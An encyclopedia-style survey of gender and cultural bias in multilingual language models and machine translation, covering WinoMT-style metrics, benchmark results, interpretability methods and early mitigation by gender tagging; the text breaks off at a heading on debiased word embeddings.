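# Cultural and gender bias in multilingual language models, and the use of interpretability to reduce it

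## Gender, culture and the parts of a language model

A multilingual language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text in many languages to predict how a piece of writing continues. People use such models to translate, answer questions and write. The training text reflects its writers' habits, including their assumptions about gender (that a doctor is a man and a nurse is a woman) and culture (that breakfast or a polite refusal looks the way it does in the United States). Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model between input and output. Since about 2020, researchers have used it to look for the parts of a model that produce these biases, and later to change those parts.

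Gender bias in machine translation is older than the current models. In 2014 the historian of science Londa Schiebinger described putting an interview with her through a commercial translation system, which repeatedly called her "he" although the text contained several feminine references to her. Google staff and other language experts listened to her for about twenty minutes at a workshop and said "We can fix that!" Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025) revisited that promise in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, reviewed 133 papers and concluded that no simple technical fix exists.

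### How languages mark gender

*Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021) sorts languages into three groups. In grammatical gender languages such as Spanish, German and Czech, every noun has a gender, and articles, adjectives and sometimes verbs agree with it. English is a "notional gender" language, which marks a person's gender on pronouns and a few nouns (mother, actress). Turkish, Finnish and Basque are genderless and use one pronoun for everyone. Basque speakers still have many ways to convey gender. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) lists words such as *mutil* (boy) and *izeba* (aunt), and first names such as Aitor and Ane.

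| Language | He is a good friend | She is a good friend | The doctor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turkish | O iyi bir arkadaş | O iyi bir arkadaş | doktor |
| Basque | Lagun ona da | Lagun ona da | medikua |
| English | He is a good friend | She is a good friend | the doctor |
| Spanish | Él es un buen amigo | Ella es una buena amiga | el doctor / la doctora |
| German | Er ist ein guter Freund | Sie ist eine gute Freundin | der Arzt / die Ärztin |
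| Czech | On je dobrý přítel | Ona je dobrá přítelkyně | lékař / lékařka |

Translating from a language higher in this table into one lower down forces the translator to choose a gender. An English speaker can write "the doctor arrived" without having any gender in mind. A Spanish translator has to write *el doctor* or *la doctora*, and a Czech translator has to mark gender on the verb as well. Researchers use the term "gender disambiguation" for choosing a gendered form when the source marks gender little or not at all. Translating from Turkish or Finnish into English forces the same choice for pronouns. In February 2025, both DeepL and Google Translate turned two Finnish sentences with the neutral pronoun *hän* into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

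Neither half of that translation is wrong by itself, since the Finnish allows any pronoun. The bias becomes visible only as a steady preference over many sentences. When the source does contain a gender cue, a single translation can be wrong. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the word "her" makes the doctor a woman, so the masculine *el doctor* is a mistake. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) presents WinoMT, an English test set made up of such sentences. A system can fail on them by following stereotypical gender (what people associate with "nurse") over factual gender (given by words such as "she" or "queen"), or by producing masculine forms whatever the cue, which is the masculine default.

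### Bias, fairness and harm

Researchers in this field define "bias" in different ways. Savoldi and Gaido's review calls a translation system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, define bias more narrowly, as a systematic tendency to rely on learned statistical regularities when the context already settles the gender. The narrow definition suits interpretability work because a researcher can test whether the pronoun affected the translation of a single sentence, but it leaves out who is harmed. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language processing and criticised this omission. They argued that calling a behaviour biased means calling it harmful, so researchers should explain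 how it is harmful and to whom.

In their scheme, stereotyping means spreading negative generalizations about a social group. In translation tests, the word covers any common association between an occupation and a gender, negative or not.

Whether a system counts as fair depends mostly on the standard a test uses, and these standards conflict. Equal accuracy for men and women is easy to defend when the source text states the gender, but when it doesn't, someone has to decide what proportion of doctors should be translated as *doctoras*. Murillo and colleagues compared translations out of Basque with employment figures from the Basque Country, where 96.5% of housekeepers are women. On average, the systems produced a masculine Spanish housekeeper about 24 times as often as those figures would predict. That is clearly bad, but a system that matched the figures perfectly would make nearly every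 housekeeper a woman, repeating the stereotype, and an even split would misrepresent the workforce. Labour statistics are therefore more useful for showing that a system overuses one gender than as a target for it to match.

Blodgett and colleagues used an existing distinction between allocational and representational harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably, demeans it or leaves it out. Thirty of the 146 papers cited allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. The imbalance persists in multilingual work. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, reviewed 106 papers and found that they analysed only representational harms. They attributed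 this to a shortage of systems that allocate resources or opportunities in most languages other than English.

Researchers disagree about whether differences in quality of service are a representational or an allocational harm. Blodgett and colleagues classed them as representational. Savoldi and Gaido's review classes them as allocational, on the grounds that a translation service is itself a resource. It seems clearest to keep service quality separate, since it is the only harm in translation that researchers have measured directly in hours. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) had 88 people correct Google Translate output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. For each sentence, one participant produced a version describing a woman and another produced a version describing a man. Correcting 250 sentences took 2 hours 27 minutes on average for the feminine versions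 and 1 hour 8 minutes for the masculine ones. About 221 of the feminine versions needed a correction, compared with 64 of the masculine. The difference in time was smaller when the English contained a gender cue (2 hours 58 minutes for feminine versions and 2 hours 11 minutes for masculine ones). Every sentence in the study required a gendered translation, so these figures apply much better to a CV or a biography than to a recipe. The usual automatic bias scores did not reflect the differences in effort.

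### What stands in for culture

Researchers study culture through proxies because, unlike gender, it is not marked directly in text. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviews about 90 papers, none of which explicitly defines culture. Instead, the papers define it implicitly through their choice of datasets. Some proxies identify a group of people, such as region (37 papers), language (35) or both (17). Others identify something the group has, such as values, food, etiquette or names. Most studies combine the two kinds, for example by looking at the festivals of one country.

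Country is a convenient stand-in for culture because surveys and statistics are reported by country. But borders are political, and people within a country differ by class, religion, ethnicity and region. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, examined the limitations sections of 57 papers. Of these papers, 36% used nationality, and 28% listed as a limitation that their stand-in was too coarse to capture variation within a group.

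Language is an imperfect proxy for culture. Spanish and Arabic each span many countries, and a label like "Arabic" usually means the standard variety. Bagheri Nezhad (2026), in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, concludes that a model can be fluent in a language and still mishandle local norms, so covering more languages does not amount to cultural competence. Using language as a proxy also complicates experiments, because if a model answers a question differently in Arabic and in English, the difference could come from cultural associations or just from uneven training in the two languages.

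Researchers measure values with questionnaires such as the World Values Survey, which makes them easy to compare across populations and models but reduces culture to the topics the questionnaire covers. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) add an old objection from anthropology, that such averages hide disagreement and change within a group. They examined 20 benchmarks and distinguished culture as knowledge (facts a model can recall), as preference (shared attitudes), as dynamics (what people do in a particular situation) and as bias (stereotypes in the output). Most of the prominent benchmarks treat culture as knowledge or preference, both of which are static.

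Although customs look more concrete, Zhou and colleagues argue that those mined from online text show what people say about a group, which may differ from how its members behave. If many web pages state that people in the American Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop", for example, those pages are evidence of what people say about Midwesterners, not of how Midwesterners talk. A system that collects statements of the form "in group X, people believe Y" therefore collects stereotypes, some of which are accurate. *The Culture Within* (2026) starts from written profiles of 75 countries and uses a language model to turn them into 9,261 test items about everyday norms. These edited profiles are presumably more careful than web pages, but they are also descriptions of a group rather than observations of it.

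Names of dishes, festivals and people are the easiest cultural markers to count, but also the most superficial. A story can have characters called Fatima and Youssef and still have them behave like a typical American family.

These stand-ins can still be useful, but "the model has an American default" can refer to different findings, depending on whether the test involved names, survey answers or table manners.

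### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current translation systems and chatbots use the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A common English word is often a single token, while a word in a low-resource language may break into several. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every vector. After the last layer, the model converts a vector into a probability for each possible next token, picks one token, and repeats the process.

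A layer has two main components. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. To update position *i*, a head computes a weight for each position *j* available to it:

weight(*i*, *j*) = softmax over *j* of ( *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d* )

Here *q* and *k* are vectors of length *d* that the head computes from the current contents of the two positions, and the softmax makes the weights positive and scales them to add up to one. The head then takes a weighted sum of a third kind of vector, *v*ⱼ, across the positions and adds the result (after one more learned transformation) to position *i*. A head could carry the gender of "her" to the position where the model is about to write the Spanish word for "doctor". The three models that Manna and colleagues examined each have 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 1,024 heads that might do this.

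The second component is the feed-forward layer, which consists of thousands of neurons and processes each position separately. In the simplest version, a neuron multiplies the incoming vector by learned weights, sums the result, and applies a function that mostly lets positive values through. It then adds its own fixed output vector, scaled by that value. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to Japanese place names and pushes the output towards Japanese foods could plausibly carry a cultural association.

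Transformers for translation come in two designs. An encoder-decoder model has one stack that reads the source sentence and another that writes the translation using the first stack's output. In a decoder-only model, the design behind most chatbots, the source and the translation form one continuous sequence, and each position can draw only on what came earlier. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her", an encoder can use "her" when processing "doctor", because every source position has access to every other. A decoder-only model processes "doctor" without access to "her", so it has to combine the two later, at the pronoun or while writing the translation. In Spanish or Italian, the article precedes the noun, so choosing *la* or *el* usually fixes the gender before the model has produced any of the word for "doctor".

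Training also happens in stages. During pretraining, the model adjusts its weights to predict large amounts of text, and most of its associations form at this stage. Instruction tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of requests paired with good responses. Developers sometimes add continued pretraining between the two, for example on translated texts.

### Correlation, attribution and intervention

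Suppose someone claims that a certain head or neuron "carries" gender. The evidence for such claims varies a great deal in strength.

The weakest kind of evidence is correlational. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property out of a model's vectors, for instance whether the doctor in the sentence is a woman. If it succeeds, the information is present in the vector in a form the classifier can use. But the model may not use that information, and a powerful probe can work out the answer itself from partial clues. Attention weights have a similar weakness, because they show which tokens a head drew from but not what information it took or whether that affected the output. Manna and colleagues compared a general model, a version of it with continued pretraining on translation data, and an instruction-tuned version of that. In one head, the average weight on the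 feminine pronoun rose from 0.11 to 0.17 to 0.19, while the share of masculine forms in sentences without a gender cue went from 85.3% to 85.6% to 75.2%. The larger rise in attention, which followed the continued pretraining, came with no reduction in masculine forms. Manna and colleagues rightly describe their attention evidence as correlational.

Attribution methods score each input word or internal part for its contribution to a particular output, such as the model's preference for *doctora* over *doctor*. One common method estimates how much that preference would change if the vector for "her" changed very slightly, then multiplies this slope by the vector. This takes so little computation that it can cover every word and neuron, which makes it useful for drawing up a shortlist. But the slope only describes small changes, so it may not predict the effect of a large one, such as deleting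 a word or switching off a neuron. Different attribution methods can also rank the same words differently, and there is no agreed way to tell which ranking is right.

Causal intervention means changing something inside the model and observing what happens. The crudest form, ablation, switches a part off. A more precise method is to run the model on a "he" sentence and on the same sentence with "she", copy one head's output from the second run into the first, and see whether the translation becomes feminine. If it does, that head's output made the difference, at least in those sentences. Causal mediation analysis is a systematic version of this method. Of the three kinds of evidence, only causal intervention supports claims about what causes the model's behavior.

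Interventions can still give misleading results. Ablating a relevant part may have no effect because another part does the same job. Ablation may also have a large effect only because setting a head's output to zero puts the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, which makes its translations worse in general. Even when neither problem arises, the effect may not be specific to bias. A head that connects all pronouns to all nouns will look like a "gender head" in any test made of "he" and "she", and removing it would harm the translation of everything else that depends on pronouns. A convincing experiment therefore also reports the intervention's other effects.

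There is much less of this evidence for culture. Adilazuarda and colleagues found no study that examined a model's internal states. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) covered more than 375 papers in *CultureMINE* and still found only a few that used mechanistic interpretability. The stand-in problem also applies inside the model. A neuron that responds to prompts about Japan but not to those about Mexico may be responding to Japanese customs, the Japanese language, or only the word "Japan". An ablation can show that the neuron matters for the test, but researchers need a differently designed test to find out which of these it responds to.

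## Measuring gender bias in translation, 2018 to 2026

### The 2018 audit of Google Translate

A simple way to look for gender bias in a translation system is to give it sentences that don't specify gender and count the masculine, feminine and neutral pronouns in its translations. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, did this with 1,019 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They put each occupation into a short sentence ("he/she is an engineer") in 12 languages that they classed as gender-neutral, including Hungarian, Turkish, Swahili and Basque, and had Google Translate turn the sentences into English. On average, 58.9% of the translations had a masculine pronoun, 11.8% a feminine one and 15.9% a neutral one. The researchers could not identify a pronoun in the rest.

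They considered a system biased if it used masculine pronouns for a job more often than men's share of that job would justify, rather than whenever the split was uneven. The table compares women's share of some US job categories with the share of "she" among translations that contained "he" or "she".

| Job category | Women in the US workforce | "She" among gendered pronouns |
| --- | --- | --- |
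| Healthcare practitioners | 75.0% | 30% |
| Education and libraries | 73.0% | 31% |
| Management | 39.8% | 14% |
| Computing and mathematics | 25.5% | 6% |
| Construction and extraction | 3.0% | 12% |
| All 1,019 occupations | 41.3% | 17% |

Google Translate clearly failed this test. It seems to have used "she" at a low rate for nearly every occupation, with stereotypes moving that rate up or down a little. It did not simply exaggerate the labour market's gender imbalances, since it used "she" for construction workers more often than workforce figures would predict.

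The averages also mix gender preferences with plain translation failures. Translations from Malay were masculine 88.4% of the time, but those from Basque only 5.5% of the time, mostly because the system produced neutral pronouns or none at all for Basque. The best-known example, which Prates and colleagues use to illustrate their method, is also flawed. Google Translate rendered the Hungarian *ő egy ápolónő* as "she's a nurse", but the suffix *-nő* means "woman", so "she" was correct. One word barely changes the totals, but it shows that a list of job titles can easily include a gender cue by mistake.

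### How WinoMT works

Stanovsky and colleagues built WinoMT to catch translation mistakes, whereas the audit could reveal only a preference. They combined two English test sets, Winogender (720 sentences) and WinoBias (3,168), which other researchers had made to test whether software can work out whom a pronoun refers to. Each sentence mentions two people by their roles, usually occupations, and has one pronoun that refers to one of them. People agree on which one about 95% of the time. Of the 3,888 sentences, 240 have a neutral pronoun, and the rest are split almost evenly between masculine and feminine.

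WinoMT also contains equal numbers of pro-stereotypical sentences (the nurse is a woman) and anti-stereotypical ones (the nurse is a man), with US labour statistics deciding which is which. Scoring a system takes three steps and needs no human translations:

1. Run all the English sentences through the translation system.
2. Find the word that translates the person in question. A program called fast_align learns from the whole batch of translations which words tend to correspond, so that it can pair "the doctor" with *el doctor*.
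3. Read off the gender of that word with a morphological analyser, which is software that labels words with their grammatical features. In Arabic it is enough to look for one letter, the *ta marbuta*, which marks the feminine.

Accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which the translation uses the gender indicated by the English pronoun. The other two scores use F1, which combines precision and recall. For masculine forms, precision (*P*) is the share of the system's masculine translations that should have been masculine, and recall (*R*) is the share of men in the source whom the system translated as men.

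F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

ΔG = F1(masculine) − F1(feminine)

ΔS = F1(pro-stereotypical sentences) − F1(anti-stereotypical sentences)

A large ΔG means the system handles men better than women, and a large ΔS means it does better when the sentence fits the stereotype.

To check the procedure, Stanovsky and colleagues had native speakers label 100 translations for each system and language. The automatic labels matched the human ones 87% of the time on average, compared with 90% agreement between the humans. That is accurate enough to compare systems, but some errors are systematic. Hebrew spells the masculine and feminine words for "baker" identically, the contracted article *l'* in French and Italian hides gender, and some professions have only one form. WinoMT counts a sentence as an error when the software finds no gender, so gender-neutral translations receive no credit.

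### The 2019 results

Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems in up to eight target languages. The selected scores below are for the services as they were in 2019.

| System and target language | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Translator, German | 74.1 | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| Google Translate, French | 63.6 | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| Amazon Translate, Hebrew | 50.5 | 10.3 | 47.3 |
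| Google Translate, Italian | 39.6 | 32.9 | 21.5 |
| SYSTRAN, Italian | 38.9 | 47.5 | 9.4 |
| SYSTRAN, Arabic | 47.0 | 49.4 | 5.3 |

Every system did better on pro-stereotypical sentences in every language, and all but Microsoft's German system did better on men than on women. Accuracy was often close to that of random guessing.

They also tried adding "pretty" before women's occupations and "handsome" before men's, which raised Google Translate's accuracy from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian. As they acknowledge, this is not a practical fix, because it requires knowing in advance whom each pronoun refers to. But it shows that one stereotype could offset another when the pronoun alone had failed.

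A small ΔS does not necessarily mean that a system translates gender well, even though ΔS looks like the most direct measure of stereotyping. SYSTRAN's Arabic system had the smallest ΔS in the study, but it also had the largest ΔG and got the gender wrong more than half the time. A system that makes nearly everyone masculine treats doctors and nurses much the same, so its ΔS is small. Microsoft's German system had the highest accuracy in the study but a ΔS of 30.2.

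### A worked example

Suppose a test set has 100 pairs of sentences. The two sentences in a pair are identical except that one has "he" and the other "she". Half the pairs involve occupations that people associate with women, and the other half occupations they associate with men.

A system that always answers in the masculine gets all 100 "he" sentences right and all 100 "she" sentences wrong, so its accuracy is 50%. Its masculine recall is 100% and its masculine precision is 50%, which gives an F1 of 67. Its feminine F1 is 0, so ΔG, the difference between the two F1 scores, is 67. It does equally well on sentences that match the stereotype and sentences that go against it, so ΔS is 0.

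A system that always follows the stereotype translates every nurse as a woman and every doctor as a man. It gets one sentence right in each pair, so its accuracy is also 50%, but its ΔG is 0 and its ΔS is 100.

| Imaginary system | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS | Pairs with both right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always masculine | 50% | 67 | 0 | 0% |
| Always follows the stereotype | 50% | 0 | 100 | 0% |
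| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Reads the pronoun | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The first two systems ignore the pronoun, and both have the same accuracy as a coin toss. Their ΔG and ΔS scores differ, but a coin toss scores 0 on both measures, as does the perfect system. Only the last column gives zero to a system whose answer never changes with the pronoun.

### Minimal Pair Accuracy and Prior Bias

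That last column is Minimal Pair Accuracy (MPA), which Manna and several of her co-authors proposed in 2025. A pair counts as correct only if both translations have the right gender. For example, a system has to produce *la bibliotecaria* when the librarian is "she" and *il bibliotecario* when the librarian is "he".

In a study for the 2026 LREC conference on language resources, Manna and colleagues added a second measure, Prior Bias, to find out what a system does when there is no cue to read. They rewrote the WinoMT sentences with "they" and "them", translated them, and calculated the split between masculine and feminine forms:

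masculine Prior Bias = masculine forms / (masculine forms + feminine forms)

This calculation excludes translations with no detectable gender. Prior Bias has no right answer to score against, so it resembles the 2018 audit more than it resembles WinoMT accuracy.

They applied the measures to English-to-Italian translation by the three 7-billion-parameter models whose attention heads they compared. Llama2 is the general model, TowerBase is Llama2 after continued pretraining, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning. The last three rows of the table cover older encoder-decoder systems.

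| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | MPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2 | 48.9% | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% |
| OPUS-MT | 42.6% | 70.1% | 20.6% | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0% | 79.6% | 41.8% | 30.2% |
| mBART | 60.9% | 83.2% | 46.5% | 38.5% |

Llama2 had an accuracy of 48.9% but an MPA of 13.1%, which is lower than a coin toss would achieve. MPA can't be higher than the accuracy for women or for men, whichever is lower. On the pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences, Llama2 averaged about 80% for men and 25% for women. If those successes were spread randomly over the pairs, about 20% of pairs would have both right. The real figure is lower, which implies that Llama2 was stereotyping, since the occupations it correctly put in the feminine were often the ones it failed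 to put in the masculine.

Llama2's overall accuracy is 48.9%, but its scores for men and women average about 52%. Including the 240 sentences with a neutral pronoun in the overall accuracies and counting them all as errors would explain the gap. In that case, a system that used no neutral forms in Italian could score at most about 94%, and one that always used the masculine would score about 47%, only two points below Llama2.

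Instruction tuning helped a lot, but not evenly. TowerInstruct's accuracy for women was more than double Llama2's, while its accuracy for men was 8 points lower. Some of that drop may be an artefact, because translations in which the software found no gender count as errors, and these made up 12.8% of TowerInstruct's output and 9.4% of Llama2's. Of the pairs that Llama2 got right, 73.4% involved occupations associated with women, and it never produced a feminine form of "mechanic". TowerInstruct's correct pairs were split almost equally. TowerInstruct still did slightly worse than mBART on both accuracy and MPA, so the newer design by itself brought no advantage on gender.

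Prior Bias is harder to interpret because Italian and Spanish conventionally use the masculine for a person whose gender is unknown. A translator who writes *il dottore* may just be following the grammar. But a system that applied this convention consistently would use the masculine for nurses as well. In Murillo and colleagues' Basque tests, nurse was the only occupation that several systems mostly translated in the feminine, though the Basque didn't indicate gender. The convention can explain much of the masculine default, but not these feminine translations of nurse.

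Prior Bias also records only the form the system chose. A model that gives the masculine a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% will both produce the masculine every time if they always pick the more likely form. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026) therefore examine the model's confidence. They argue that a model should be confident when only one translation is correct and uncertain when the source is ambiguous. By that standard, the model at 51% is much less biased than the model at 99%.

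### Newer models

Later in 2026, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, repeated the measurements with more models and four target languages, then switched off attention heads to look for the cause. GemmaX2 and TowerPlus are translation models built on Gemma2, a general model. Each cell gives MPA followed by masculine Prior Bias.

| Model | Italian | Spanish | French | German |
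| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2 | 12.9% / 85.8% | 16.4% / 85.6% | 15.5% / 81.4% | 20.4% / 87.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 33.3% / 76.3% | 43.6% / 77.7% | 37.9% / 73.3% | 46.5% / 77.2% |
| Gemma2 | 10.2% / 85.7% | 20.4% / 87.4% | 10.4% / 83.7% | 23.9% / 86.1% |
| GemmaX2 | 43.2% / 78.1% | 72.2% / 73.4% | 55.8% / 73.0% | 68.1% / 69.1% |
| TowerPlus | 64.3% / 89.1% | 87.0% / 92.8% | 70.5% / 90.6% | 79.9% / 89.4% |

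TowerPlus is by far the best of these models at following the pronoun, but it also has the strongest masculine default. Its Prior Bias is higher in every language than that of the Gemma2 model it came from. In the earlier Italian study, MPA rose as the masculine default weakened, but TowerPlus shows that a model can learn to follow "she" and still use masculine forms when the text doesn't specify gender. It is a big improvement over TowerInstruct for translating a biography full of pronouns, but probably worse for translating "I am a doctor".

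Results also vary widely between languages. TowerPlus resolves 87.0% of pairs in Spanish but 64.3% in Italian, so a model's score in one language does not reliably predict its score in another, even a closely related one.

The same paper opens with an error ChatGPT made on 26 July 2026. In the English sentence, a cook makes soup for the housekeeper "because he helped clean the room". ChatGPT translated "the housekeeper" as the feminine *la governante*, as it did when the sentence had "she". The Italian for the "he" version also drops the pronoun, as Italian usually does, so a reader can't tell that the housekeeper is a man. Manna and colleagues had published a similar housekeeper error from September 2025, along with one in which a farmer referred to as "she" became the masculine *il contadino*.

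These examples show that a widely used chatbot could still make the mistake in mid-2026, but not how often it does. The word is also awkward to test. The paper expects the masculine form *il governante*, but in everyday Italian this usually means a man who governs, so even a careful translator would hesitate to use it.

Systematic scores for the large commercial models are fewer and older. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests, includes the WinoMT set-up in seven languages and reports bias scores, with higher scores meaning more bias. GPT-4.1 scored between 0.224 and 0.272 depending on the language, and DeepSeek-V3 between about 0.273 and 0.296. In Arabic, Claude 4 had the lowest score, 0.194, and the worst model scored 0.573. Most of the variation was therefore between models, not languages. OpenAI and Anthropic have released several generations of models since then, so these scores are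 a weak guide to bias in the models people use at the end of 2026.

### Labour statistics and Basque

WinoMT depends on English pronouns, so it can't test translation out of a language that has no "he" or "she". When Murillo and colleagues translated it into Basque, many pairs of sentences became identical. They removed the duplicates, corrected unnatural sentences and adapted details such as currencies and emergency numbers. The result, WinoMTeus, has 1,827 sentences and 78 occupations. To compare the translations with Basque employment figures, the researchers had 15 systems translate the sentences into Spanish, and 14 of the systems also translated them into French.

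One measure was the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and how often a system translated that occupation as feminine. For Spanish, GPT-5 had the highest correlation of the 15 systems, at 0.49, compared with 0.39 for Google Translate, 0.26 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. A system with a high correlation can still make nearly all occupations masculine, because correlation only measures whether it ranks them in roughly the right order.

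Their second measure addresses this by dividing the share of masculine translations by men's share of the job and subtracting one. A score of 0 means that the two shares match, and a score of 1 means that the masculine share is twice men's share of the job. Housekeepers have the highest average score, 23.4 in Spanish, followed by tailors at 12.4 and receptionists at 7.7.

Men are 3.5% of Basque housekeepers, so a system that always used the masculine would score about 27.6 on that word. It would score about 8.3 for receptionists and 1 for an occupation with equal numbers of men and women. The order of the list therefore mostly reflects how few men do each job. The scores still show that the systems nearly always used the masculine for all three occupations.

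Housekeepers were translated as masculine here and as feminine in ChatGPT's Italian, against the evidence in both cases. There may be several reasons, since the languages and systems differ, but the contrast suggests that a bias score depends on the word and the language pair as much as on the model.

Murillo and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, translation into Basque. They took 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences from news and travel sites, made a masculine and a feminine version of each, and checked whether systems translated one version better than the other. Most differences were under one point on a 100-point quality scale and not statistically significant. The gender of the person in the source seems to matter little for quality when the target language doesn't require a gender.

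### Ordinary sentences

All the WinoMT variants consist of invented sentences about occupations. To study more natural text, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026), in *ConGA*, annotated English sentences from an existing collection based on TED talks, along with Italian translations by TowerInstruct and mBART. They tagged every mention of a person in the English as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, but in the Italian they tagged only words whose grammar shows a gender, such as adjectives and participles. Numbers on the tags identify the person each word refers to.

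Of the 1,559 English tags, 909 were ambiguous, mostly because people in talks often say "I", "you" and "we". WinoMT's main scores don't cover ambiguous cases. When the Italian translation gave an ambiguous person a gender, TowerInstruct used the masculine 215 times and the feminine 35 times, while mBART used them 221 and 29 times. TowerInstruct therefore used the masculine in 86% of these cases, compared with about 75% in the neutral version of WinoMT. The difference may arise because WinoMT, unlike ordinary speech, includes as many occupations associated with women as with men.

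TowerInstruct was inconsistent even about the gender of a single person. When it translated "you're still dry, you're just being nice" into Italian, it described the same person with a feminine adjective (*asciutta*) and then a masculine one (*bravo*).

When the English made it clear that someone was a woman, the models did much better than on WinoMT. TowerInstruct used the feminine 104 times and the masculine 8 times, so it was right 93% of the time, compared with 52% for women on WinoMT. For mBART the figures were 78% and 46.5%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because ConGA's counts leave out people whose gender the Italian doesn't show, whereas WinoMT treats them as errors. WinoMT is also harder, because its sentences have two people and a single pronoun that often comes late, while a speaker describing her grandmother will give several cues. WinoMT scores are therefore best read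 as results on difficult cases, not as error rates for everyday translation. The ConGA counts are small, though, and cover one language pair.

### The cost of corrections

None of these scores measures the extra work a wrong gender creates for the person who has to correct it. The post-editing study by Savoldi and colleagues found that correcting Google Translate's output took about twice as long when the text referred to women as when it referred to men. The study also examined who pays for the extra time.

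Translation agencies sometimes charge for corrections according to how much of the text the translator changes. Under one common pricing scheme, the average Italian set of about 5,600 words would cost €177.30 in the masculine version and €202.63 in the feminine one. Under the other, a fixed price per word, both versions would cost €177.30, and the translator wouldn't be paid for the extra work. The 14% difference under the first scheme is a little fragile because the price jumps when the edit rate passes 10 and the feminine version's rate was 10.92, but the feminine version requires more work wherever an agency sets that threshold.

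The relative gap was wider among high-school students than among professional translators. The students took 2 hours 8 minutes to correct 250 Italian sentences so that they referred to women, and 29 minutes to correct the same sentences so that they referred to men. The professionals took 2 hours 38 minutes and 57 minutes. The students changed little apart from the gendered words, so their times are probably the better estimate of how long correcting gender alone takes. The professionals also improved the rest of the translation, which added time to both versions.

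Savoldi and colleagues then checked whether an automatic score could have predicted these differences. They used BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation, and calculated the gap in BLEU between the feminine and masculine versions of each sentence. This gap had a correlation of −0.19 with the gap in editing and −0.18 with the gap in time. A negative correlation is expected, since a higher BLEU score should mean less work, but these correlations are too weak to be of much use. They did not test WinoMT accuracy or MPA in this way, so it is unclear how much time a translator would save by switching to a model with a better MPA.

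## Reducing gender bias through data, tags and prompts, from 2018

Developers can reduce gender errors by changing a model's training data, input or prompt, without knowing how the model produces the errors. These simpler methods are the baseline for methods based on interpretability. Studies usually compare methods by how much WinoMT accuracy rises and how much general translation quality falls. Most measure general quality with BLEU on ordinary news or speeches.

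### Telling the system the gender

Sometimes the source text doesn't give a translation system the speaker's gender, which the translation depends on. "I am happy" becomes *je suis heureux* in French for a man and *je suis heureuse* for a woman. In *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation* (2019, first presented in 2018), Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way looked up the gender of each speaker in a set of European Parliament speeches and put a tag such as "FEMALE" in front of every English sentence before training.

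The tags raised BLEU from 37.8 to 39.3 for French and by about 0.3 points for Italian and Danish. Spanish didn't improve, although its adjectives also mark the speaker's gender, and Finnish lost about half a point. Even the French gain probably didn't come mainly from better gender agreement, since it was almost as large for male speakers (1.1 points) as for female ones (1.2). The researchers think the tagged system also learned differences in word choice. In their data, for example, *croire* ("believe") ranked higher among men's most frequent words than among women's. A system that learns such differences could introduce a new bias by making a woman sound less certain than she was.

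This method predates the WinoMT test and has no score on it. One tag per sentence would not be enough for WinoMT, because each sentence mentions two people. Stafanovičs, Bergmanis and Pinnis (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations*, therefore labelled individual words. In training, they labelled each English word with the grammatical gender of its translation, and hid some labels at random so that the system could also work without them. A new sentence has no translation to copy labels from, so the researchers used a coreference tool, software that works out whom a pronoun refers to. If the tool linked "her" to "doctor", they labelled "doctor" as feminine.

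With the better of two tools, WinoMT accuracy rose from 48.6% to 74.4% in French and from 66.7% to 81.5% in German. Accuracy in Latvian, Lithuanian and Russian rose by between 9 and 19 points. With correct labels instead of the tool's guesses, French reached 81.5% and German 89.0%. BLEU also rose when the labels came from the reference translation, but those labels reveal part of that translation.

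The coreference tool also seems to be biased toward stereotypes. In German, correct labels cut the accuracy gap between pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences from 14.4 points to 1.7, while the tool's labels cut it only to 11.1. In Latvian, the tool's labels nearly doubled the gap. Labelling works well when someone knows the right gender, but otherwise some of the bias comes from the tool that chooses the labels.

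### Debiased word embeddings

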